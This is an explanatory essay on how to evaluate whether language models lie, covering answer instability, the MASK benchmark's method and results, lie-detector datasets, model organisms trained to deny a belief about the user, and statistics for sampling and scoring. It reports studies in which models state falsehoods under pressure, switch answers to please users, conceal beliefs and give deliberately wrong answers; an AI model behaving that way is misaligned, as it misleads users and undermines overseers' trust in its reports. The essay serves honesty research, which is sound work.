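One way to test whether a model's answers can properly vary is to use legal cases on which judges disagreed. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model change the names and summarise the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked three models which party should win, repeating the question 20 times per case with identical text, temperature 0 and the most deterministic other settings the provider allowed. They called a model unstable on a case if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

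| Model | Cases with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also ran o1 on 50 of the cases at its fixed temperature of 1, and it was unstable on 28%. These models are now old. The test is also strict. If a model favours one party 95% of the time, two of its answers will conflict less than 10% of the time, but 20 answers will contain a conflict about 64% of the time. Claude was by far the most stable of the three models in the table, but it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o did.

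A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight they gave the arguments, much as the judges had differed. If the law leaves such a case open, neither answer has to be false, so the conflict doesn't show that the model made an error. *Caveat Lector* (2024) says that identical questions should get identical answers, but accepts that several answers may be viable when a question allows more than one legal approach.

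Even so, a decision that depends on which answer is sampled is flawed, because two litigants with identical cases could get opposite results. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who lost his post for settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Either outcome might have been defensible, but the parents were entitled to a decision based on the facts of their case. A model that gives sound reasons each time is better than a coin, but if it would have found equally sound reasons for the other side on another run, its reasons did not determine the decision.

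Whether different answers conflict depends on what the user asked for. If a lawyer asks for an argument for the appeal, each sample can give a different one without conflict, because none of them is a verdict on who should win. If the user asks who should win, the model could say that the case is close, explain which issues could decide it, and lean one way. It could give that same answer in every sample even though the law is unsettled. If it instead flatly names one party in half the samples and the other party in the rest, a reader who sees only one sample can't tell that the question is open.

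Variation among answers is also an unreliable guide to whether a question is open. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (Balani and Panda, 2026) collected 30 responses per question from Gemini at temperature 0.7. The instability score averaged 0.19 for unresolvable philosophical questions and 0.11 for questions with a verifiable answer. The score measures differences in meaning rather than contradictions, and each group had only four questions. But *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found less variation on real cases of rare, undiagnosed disease than on questions from the US medical licensing exam, even though the exam questions have agreed answers.

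Who directed *Fight Club* is a settled fact, so "Fincher" and "Coppola" can't both be acceptable answers, however one weighs the evidence. If the model is uncertain, it can express that uncertainty in every sample. If it instead tells one user "Fincher" and another "Coppola" without qualification, at least one of them has received a false answer, whether or not the same speaker gave both.

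## When a false answer counts as a lie

A model that names Sofia Coppola as the director of *Fight Club* has said something false. It has lied only if it believed the name was wrong and meant the user to accept it. An evaluator who accuses a model of lying must therefore establish both what it said and what it believed, and usually infers both from sampled answers. Suppose the model answers "Fincher" to a neutral question, then "Coppola" when it has a reason to answer differently. It may have hidden what it believed, or it may have had no settled belief and sampled a different name the second time.

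Researchers disagree about where a model must hold a contrary belief for its false answer to count as a lie. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a false statement as a lie if the model "knows" the truth "in a demonstrable sense". Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. According to Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, that work accepts a contrary belief that the model holds in any context. Cooney, Africa and Irving instead require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. This requirement matters a great deal if each conversation instance is a separate speaker, because the neutral answer then comes from one speaker and the false answer from another. The first speaker's belief can't make the second a liar unless the second shares it.

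### How MASK identifies lies

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They collected 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a yes-or-no or numerical answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. People wrote a pressure prompt for each one, which gives the model an incentive to state a falsehood without telling it to lie. The test then has four steps:

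1. The evaluator runs the pressure prompt once. A language model acting as judge records which answer to the proposition the response gives. Replies that commit to nothing, such as "some people say", count as evasion.
2. The evaluator asks the model about the same proposition three times with a neutral prompt. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions about related details follow.
3. If these answers agree, they establish the model's belief. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, it has "no belief" on this item.
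4. A program compares the pressured statement with the belief and counts a mismatch as a lie. Evasions and items without a belief never count as lies.

The last step does not use the true answer. A model that wrongly believes the rate was below 5%, but states under pressure that it was above 5%, counts as lying even though its statement is true. This fits the usual definition of a lie, except that the procedure does not check for an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues say they built that intention into the scenarios instead.

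One of the six kinds of example has no belief questions because the prompt supplies the facts. In one scenario, the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination, and its manager wants it to talk about a packaging defect. The test assumes the model believes what the prompt says about the contamination.

The table gives results for six of the models, with accuracy as the share of examples where the model's belief was correct:

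| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are no guide to how often current models lie.

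To validate the method, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the verdicts based on their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. This shows that the judge usually classifies the answers correctly, but not that the models held the beliefs attributed to them. After GPT-4o's pressured answers, they also asked it a question designed to take it out of its assigned role. Its reports of whether it had lied agreed with the test in 83.6% of cases. This is better evidence of belief, but a model that had merely sampled a different answer could also reject its false statement afterwards.

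### How random sampling can create a false charge

Some arithmetic on a simplified model shows how chance alone can make an honest model look like a liar. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, whether or not it is under pressure, and that all samples are independent. The pressure has no effect, so there is nothing to call a lie. The test still records one if the three neutral answers all say "yes" and the pressured answer says "no", or the reverse:

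$$0.8^3 \times 0.2 + 0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.1088$$

The model therefore counts as a liar about 11% of the time. If five neutral answers have to match, the figure falls to about 7%, and with a single neutral answer it would be 32%. The same calculation for other models gives:

| How often the model says "yes" | No belief, three answers | Counted as a lie, three answers | No belief, five answers | Counted as a lie, five answers |
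|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | 1.0% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 14% | 4.3% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 27% | 7.4% | 41% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 48% | 10.9% | 67% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 94% | 3.1% |

Extra questions reduce false charges mainly by removing items from the test. Among the items where the 80% model appears to have a belief, the pressured answer contradicts that belief 21% of the time with three neutral answers and 20% with five. Ren and colleagues also report results that exclude items without a belief, and there this model would appear to lie on about a fifth of the remaining items. In another version, they run each pressure prompt ten times and count a lie if any run contradicts the belief. That would raise the false charges against this model to about 47% with three neutral answers.

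Real answers may not be independent. With greedy decoding, for example, the three identical questions would nearly always get identical answers, so only the indirect questions would test the belief. The paper does not state a temperature, but the pressured answers evidently varied, because GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples in one run and on 63.0% of them in at least one of ten runs.

The test also rarely finds that an erratic model has lied. Suppose a model says "yes" half the time when the question is neutral, but always says "no" when that would please a client. With five neutral answers, the test finds no belief, and so no lie, on 94% of such items. Strictly speaking, that is correct, since a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. But the client's interest still determined the model's answer, and a user who reads a flat "no" will think the model knows the answer.

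This helps explain why the least accurate model in the table also lied least. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. They suspected that smaller models might have fewer beliefs to contradict. When they left out items on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation with honesty weakened, and on the ten-run measure it disappeared. The claim that larger models are less honest therefore depends partly on how one treats those items.

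### Random changes in later datasets

A larger dataset shows that random changes are a practical problem. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, some built on MASK scenarios. They asked each question neutrally and again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about each one, which changed about 25% of the labels.

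The two sets of labels differed most on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Adding a user's opinion to the question sometimes moved the model's answer towards that opinion and sometimes away from it. The original labels counted every move towards the user as a lie, although many of these moves were probably random. GPT-5's labels are uncertain too. They matched a human annotator's on all ten sycophancy cases compared and on eight of ten factual cases from MASK, but twenty cases are too few to rely on heavily.

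In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) take a model's answer to a multiple-choice science question as its "true belief". They then repeat the question with a short biography of the user, who might have a doctorate in mathematics and favour another option. If the model switches to the user's option, they count the new answer as a lie. Llama 3.3 70B switched answers on 8.5% of the questions, and less often when it had been more confident in its first answer.

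To improve the data, they kept only cases where the original answer had a probability above 0.5. This filter is weak if the answers are sampled. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.6 and the other three options share the rest equally. If asked again without mentioning the user's opinion, the model would still switch to the option the user favours about 13% of the time.

But the switches don't look like pure chance. Ying and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish them from control cases in which the model agreed with the user without changing its answer. The probe separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the model's internal activity differed when agreeing with the user meant contradicting its earlier answer. It is less clear that this difference marks a lie, because probes trained on ordinary true and false statements separated the groups barely better than chance.

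### Lying as a shift between distributions

An evaluator could instead sample both prompts many times and define lying as a shift in the answer distribution under pressure. One way to measure the shift is the total variation distance. If $P_N(a)$ and $P_P(a)$ are the probabilities of an answer *a* under the neutral and pressured prompts, the distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|P_P(a) - P_N(a)\right|$$

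The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Suppose the 40/35/25 split for *Fight Club* becomes 10% Fincher, 80% Coppola and 10% Tarantino when the model speaks for a client who insists that Coppola directed the film. The three differences are 30, 45 and 15 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.45.

This measure clears the model that says "yes" 80% of the time under both prompts, since its distance is zero. It also detects the client's influence on the erratic model, which has a distance of 0.5. But it needs many samples. With 20 runs of each prompt, the 80% model would show an apparent shift of about 10 percentage points on average by chance.

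Even an exact measurement doesn't identify which answers are lies. Coppola's share rose from 35% to 80%, so if the pressure only turned other answers into "Coppola", it caused 45 of every 80 "Coppola" answers, and the other 35 would have appeared anyway. A user can't tell from the distributions which kind of answer she received. The measure also doesn't require the model to have a belief. The model that was split between three names became more likely to say "Coppola", which may be dishonest in a broad sense, but it had no firm view to contradict.

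A shift can also be reasonable, because the new prompt may contain evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and the new prompt mentions that a mathematician who is right on 90% of such questions favours B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of B should rise to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. Switching to B is therefore reasonable, but a dataset that treats the first answer as the model's lasting belief would label the second a lie.

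### Why a shift does not show intent

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that many supposed examples of deception have other explanations, even when the pressured prompt clearly caused the false answer. One is that the prompt changed the model's belief. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect, which suggests that Gemini did not treat the original prompt as just an instruction to play a part. If Gemini took that prompt to be true, it was sincerely wrong about which model it was.

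A model may also give a false answer because it is role-playing. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure and added descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models judged most MASK prompts far less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have become suspicious only because they were asked.

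The role-play objection is stronger for some MASK scenarios than others. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious fiction, and a press statement can mislead the public even if the model drafted it as role-play. But calling a statement a lie stretches the definition when nobody inside or outside the conversation is likely to believe it.

A false answer can also be an awkward attempt to follow instructions. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the user says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to obstruct the user. Someone who wants to deceive doesn't normally announce it. Gemma may have given a wrong answer as a substitute for refusing, because the format didn't allow a refusal, although it might instead have tried to deceive the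 user and been unable to avoid revealing it.

Finally, the behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead whenever it feels threatened, but a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice would show a very large shift when Alice asks, though it may not be trying to make her believe anything. One can test for a reflex by changing what the listener knows, since a reflex would continue even if the listener already knew the truth. A poker player would stop bluffing if his opponent had seen his cards.

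Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, which is narrower than lying. A person who automatically says "I'm fine" while feeling terrible has no elaborate plan but may still be lying. The reflex objection rules out an ordinary lie only if the model did not represent its answer as false.

### What regenerating an answer can reveal

Shanahan and colleagues propose a simple test to find out why a dialogue agent said something false. The user regenerates the answer many times and looks at how much its meaning varies:

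- If the false answers are scattered, the agent is making things up.
- If they are nearly all the same, the agent may be speaking in good faith from wrong information in its weights.
- A deceptive agent may also repeat one false answer, but it is likely to answer differently when other users ask.

In their example, someone has set up an agent to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The agent has to mislead the first about the age and the second about the mileage. An investigator who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the deception by comparing the answers. On their account, the test distinguishes three kinds of role-play rather than three states of mind.

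By this test, the incorrect names in the *Fight Club* example look like fabrication. But the test was written for base models and works less well for today's assistants. Further training can make a model repeat a guess, which may explain GPT-4.1's stable errors on science questions. Greedy decoding would also make almost any fabrication look stable.

A lying model's false answers can also vary between samples. A model hiding Fincher's name could say Coppola in one sample, Tarantino in the next and Spielberg in a third. The evidence of lying would be that Fincher almost never appears, although he is the usual answer to a neutral question. Checking whether different users get the same answer is unreliable, because a lying model may tell everyone the same falsehood, and an honest model may change its answer when users supply different evidence.

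Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked inside two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, to explain false answers. They compared the probabilities of the models' answers with those of a probe trained to recognise correct ones. Asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, for example, a model may favour "yes" while the probe favours "no". Earlier researchers had taken such conflicts as a sign of lying. Liu and colleagues distinguish three patterns:

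- In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer confidently, while the probe is unsure.
- In what they call "deception", in quotation marks, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In heterogeneity, the model's output is more reliable on some questions and the probe on others.

Most of the conflicts were confabulation or heterogeneity. Confident contradictions between output and probe were rare on two of the three question sets. They were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where the models' own answers were right 50% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Liu and colleagues used one question format per experiment and thought that a better one might change the results, especially on CREAK. The models may therefore have had trouble with the format rather than been lying.

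Heterogeneity also undermines the idea that the probe reveals what the model really thinks. On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted combination of the two reached 90.5%. If the output merely concealed what the probe revealed, combining them should not have helped. Liu and colleagues use the word "deception" but make no claim about intent. They say a conflict between output and probe is necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

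The work of Liu and colleagues also exposes a gap in Shanahan's resampling test. They use "confabulation" differently from Farquhar and colleagues, for whom it means wrong answers that change from sample to sample. In the pattern they describe, the output is confident, so regenerating it returns the same wrong answer nearly every time. Under Shanahan's test, that answer would count as given in good faith, although the internal evidence for it is weak.

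### Finding the belief in the same conversation

When a model gives different answers in separate conversations, chance or a change of belief could always explain the difference. Using a reasoning model can avoid both problems, because the model may write down what it believes just before it says something else. If the model concludes in its chain of thought that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, decides to conceal this, and then names Coppola in its answer, a single sample contains both the belief and the statement.

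Cooney and colleagues used this method for 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. One of them believes the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine forms. But when asked whether it believes the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and answers that it has no information. The researchers discarded any sample whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

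This example also shows how a neutral question can fail. The model has learned to deny its belief whenever anyone asks about it directly, so it gives the same denial with or without pressure. A MASK-style test would record the denial as its belief, and the distance between the two distributions would be zero. The translation reveals the belief because the question doesn't mention it.

The reasoning is not conclusive evidence, because the researchers trained the models on transcripts that contained it, and the models might have learned to write it without relying on it. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the models on kinds of questions that the training had not covered, where the user's gender mattered only indirectly. The model based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the expected gender in 78% of cases, and the one based on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%. An earlier model that other researchers had trained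 to treat the user as female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because some questions could be answered well without using it.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They also checked labels in a dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues, built from questions about hazardous knowledge. In that dataset, a wrong answer counts as a possible lie if the model answers correctly under several harmless wordings. A second model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and in 13% of those labelled honest. If many of the answers marked correct are wrong, some of the responses labelled as lies were correct.

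They built a separate dataset, Varied Deception, from trivia questions and prompts that encourage honesty or lying. They include a question only if the model answers it correctly under a neutral prompt, which they take as evidence that the model believes the answer. They accept that some role-play prompts may change what the model believes, and they use the dataset mainly to compare lie detectors.

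The choice of evidence affects which detectors appear to work. On the trained organisms, a language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. But the researchers selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which favoured the detector that reads it. They call the underlying problem circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.

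Smith and colleagues add that a more capable model might deceive without writing down its intention. An evaluator who relied only on the chain of thought would then label its lies as honest answers. For a model that gives no visible reasoning, the evaluator has to go back to comparing answers across conversations.

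## How honesty evaluations sample, score and report

An evaluator who compares a model's answers has to decide how many to draw, at what settings, and how to turn them into a score. Depending on these choices, a model with the 40/35/25 split on *Fight Club* can be scored as wrong 60% of the time, always right, or almost certain to fail.

### What published tests do

SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues) has 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the set to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates and faulty labels. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test, FACTS Parametric, with 2,104 questions that five open-weight models had all failed. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000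 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and instructs the model to answer only if it is confident. All four measure accuracy and willingness to admit ignorance, whereas MASK tests honesty directly.

"Not stated" in the table means that the description of the method gives no figure.

| Test | Answers per question | Temperature | Scoring rule | What counts as the model's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
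| SimpleQA, main scores | Not stated | Not stated | Share correct, share correct among attempted questions, and the harmonic mean of the two | The delivered answer |
| SimpleQA, calibration test | 100 | 1 | Accuracy of the most frequent answer, compared with its share | The plurality answer, with its share as the confidence |
| SimpleQA Verified | Not stated | Each provider's standard setting | As for SimpleQA | The delivered answer |
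| FACTS Parametric | Not stated | Not stated | Share correct, averaged over three grades of each response | The delivered answer |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | Not stated | Correct answers minus incorrect ones | The delivered answer |
| MASK, main scores | 1 under pressure, usually 3 or 5 neutral | Not stated | A lie if the pressured answer contradicts the belief | The delivered answer, checked against a stable belief |
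| MASK, ten-run version | 10 under pressure, with the same neutral questions | Not stated | A lie if any of the ten contradicts the belief | Each of the ten answers |
| Coherence test by Graham and colleagues | 20 | Mostly default settings | Entropy of the incompatible positions | All the answers together |

The main scores mostly count the delivered answer as the claim. That suits a user who asks once, but one answer per question doesn't show what the model would have said if sampled again. The three grades in FACTS Parametric don't show this either, because they resample the grader and not the model. If the one response wrongly names Coppola, all three grades should be "incorrect".

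Haas and colleagues also resampled a grader, ten times per response at a temperature of 2, to find responses for which its grades varied. They then tightened the instructions for hedged answers, so that a response listing several candidates counts as not attempted unless it gives one as its answer. "It was either David Fincher or Sofia Coppola" would count as not attempted. "I'm not sure, but it may have been Sofia Coppola" would count as incorrect, although it is almost perfectly faithful to the model's divided answers.

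Developers also assess honesty before releasing a model, as Anthropic (2026) did in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. To interpret any percentage in such a document, a reader needs to know the number of answers per question, the sampling settings and the scoring rule.

### One distribution under several rules

The following results all describe the same model and the same question, with independent samples at temperature 1 unless the table says otherwise.

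| Rule | Result for *Fight Club* | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single answers that are false | 60% | Whether users who ask once can rely on the reply |
| Most frequent of very many answers | Correct | Whether to build a system that takes a vote |
| Greedy answer | Correct | Whether to deploy the model at temperature zero |
| All of three answers correct | 6.4% | Whether to use the model in a process that asks three times and needs the right name each time |
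| Three answers agree | 12% | How often a program that insists on agreement would return a name |
| At least one of ten answers false | Over 99.9% | Whether to deploy the model where one false answer would do serious harm |
| At least one of ten answers correct | 99.4% | Whether a separate checker would have a correct answer to find |

The chance that three answers agree is 0.4³ + 0.35³ + 0.25³, or 12.25%. Agreement on Fincher accounts for 6.4 of those 12.25 percentage points, so the program would be right about 52% of the time when it returned a name. That improves on 40%, but the program would return nothing in about seven cases out of eight.

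If an evaluation fails a model for any false answer in a series of samples, the failure rate depends heavily on the number of samples and means little without it. If a model answers falsely with probability *p*, the chance of at least one false answer in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that answers falsely 1% of the time fails a ten-sample test about 10% of the time and a hundred-sample test about 63% of the time.

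The full MASK results that Ren and colleagues report show how much a model's measured lying rate can depend on whether evaluators count lies in a single run or in any of ten. In single runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples and the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B on 26.9%. Counting a lie in any of ten runs, the figures were 42.1% and 57.7%. If every example had carried the same 27% chance of a lie, both models would have lied at least once on about 95% of them. Both models' lies were therefore concentrated on particular prompts, Claude's more so. The single-run rate better indicates how often a pressured answer will be a lie, while the ten-run rate matters more if users can keep regenerating a reply until they get the one they want. Part of the gap between the two rates may come from answers that differ from the recorded belief by chance.

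A scoring rule must also put a price on wrong answers. Wei and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *p* points (here *p* is a penalty, not a probability). A model that is right with probability *q* gains on average by answering only if

$$q - p(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 and multiplies the average score by 100. On a set of questions all like the *Fight Club* one, the model would score 40 − 60 = −20 with sampled answers, 0 if it refused every time, and 100 with greedy decoding.

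The penalty for errors can change which model scores higher. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of them and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3. Under the AA-Omniscience rule, these figures would give GPT-5 about 25 points and o3 about 16. Plain accuracy rewards guessing, so a model gains from recognising a poor guess only if errors are penalised.

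### Variation between questions and between samples

A test score is uncertain for two reasons. Another set of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have drawn different answers to the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random selection from a much larger pool and splits the score on question *i* into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

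Here $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question over unlimited resampling, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the draw. For *Fight Club*, $x_i$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon_i$ is 0.6 when the model says "Fincher" and −0.4 when it says anything else. If the evaluator asks *n* questions and averages *K* answers to each, the standard error of the overall score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}}$$

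where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $\epsilon_i$. Adding questions reduces both sources of error, while adding answers per question reduces only the second. An evaluator doesn't have to estimate the two parts separately. It is enough to average the answers to each question, compute the variance of those averages across questions, divide by *n* and take the square root. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

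When each question has one answer that is either right or wrong, the formula reduces to the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, where *s* is the overall score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the 2,104 questions of FACTS Parametric, which gives an interval of plus or minus 1.8 points, the same as Cheng and colleagues report.

Suppose two models each score 40% on 1,000 questions. The first is divided on every question, as in the *Fight Club* example, and the second always gets 400 questions right and 600 wrong. Their standard errors, in percentage points, are:

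| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Right 40% of the time on every question | 1.55 | 0.49 |
| Always right on 40% of the questions, always wrong on the rest | 1.55 | 1.55 |

With one answer per question, the two models look the same, although the first gives conflicting answers to every question and the second never does. A second answer to each question would be enough to distinguish them. The table also shows why an evaluator must not treat 10,000 answers to 1,000 questions as 10,000 independent results, because doing so would give a standard error of 0.49 for both models, less than a third of the correct figure for the second.

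Related questions create the same problem. An honesty test might ask about one fact in five wordings, and a model that lacks the fact will probably fail all five. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within such groups. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 points for the ordinary one.

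How many answers to draw depends on how much of the variance comes from sampling. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half. Unlimited resampling can reduce it by at most two thirds, because the variation between questions remains. If the answer is a single token and the evaluator can see its probability, they can use that probability as the score and avoid the variance from sampling answers. This doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

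Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the questions are true or false and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature 1, the score on a single answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. At temperature zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half. The sampling variance disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total is the same and resampling can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from one third to 1, the model is right 67% of the time at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero. Testing at temperature zero makes sense if the deployed system will also run that way.

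Jackson and colleagues justify their single pass through AA-Omniscience by repeating the test ten times on some models, which gave a standard deviation below 0.005 for each. They presumably mean half a point on their scale from −100 to 100, since changing one answer from correct to incorrect moves the index by 0.03 points. The repeats are good evidence that a rerun on the same 6,000 questions would give nearly the same score, but they don't measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is larger. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in the original results, 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct. For those figures, the choice of questions gives a standard error of about 1.1 points and an interval from 2.7 to 6.9.

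To compare two models, Miller recommends computing the difference between their scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. By his formula, if the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question halves the variance of the comparison.

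### How many true answers rule out a rare falsehood

Error bars based on a normal distribution fail when a test finds no false answers at all, because the estimated standard error is then zero. The evaluator can instead ask how high the true rate could be. If a model answers a question falsely with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

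$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Ten true answers out of ten are compatible with a false rate of up to 26%. That limit falls to 14% if all of 20 answers are true, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. Even after 1,000 true answers, an evaluator can't rule out that about 3,000 in every million users would receive a false one. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 answers with no errors.

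The bound applies only to what the evaluator sampled. If a model answers a thousand different questions once each and every answer is true, its average false rate on questions of that kind is limited to 0.3%, but the evaluator learns little about any one question. A model that gets a particular question wrong 90% of the time would still answer it correctly in one test out of ten. Repeating a question under greedy decoding doesn't help either, because the repeated answers are not independent draws from the distribution that users would sample from.

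Drawing thousands of answers to thousands of questions is expensive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose extrapolating from a smaller test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 0.01 will usually pass a test that draws one answer, but the probability itself reveals a risk that the single answer hides. If a deployment draws one answer to each of *n* prompts with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

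$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If each of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing an unwanted output, the chance that at least one does is 63%. In practice a few prompts are far riskier than the rest, and a larger deployment is likely to include riskier ones than the test did. To forecast how risky, Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls roughly linearly as $\psi$ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. With a test of 1,000 prompts, they can estimate the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

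They tried this on four models, two versions of Claude and the corresponding base models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. An underestimate is the more dangerous error because it makes a model seem safer than it is.

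The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, and a forecast that depends on ten prompts can change substantially with a new test set. For most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a specified harmful text from the model's token probabilities, which many current services don't provide. These misuse results don't show how well the method would forecast false answers. Falsehoods may be harder to forecast because the evaluator needs a correct answer for every question and can't look for the same few words each time.

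### Thresholds for what a model knows

Developers can also use repeated answers in training, to teach a model when to say that it doesn't know. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, did this with Meta's Llama 2 Chat models and 8,000 trivia questions. They sampled ten answers to each question, compared them with the reference answer and built the training examples in several ways:

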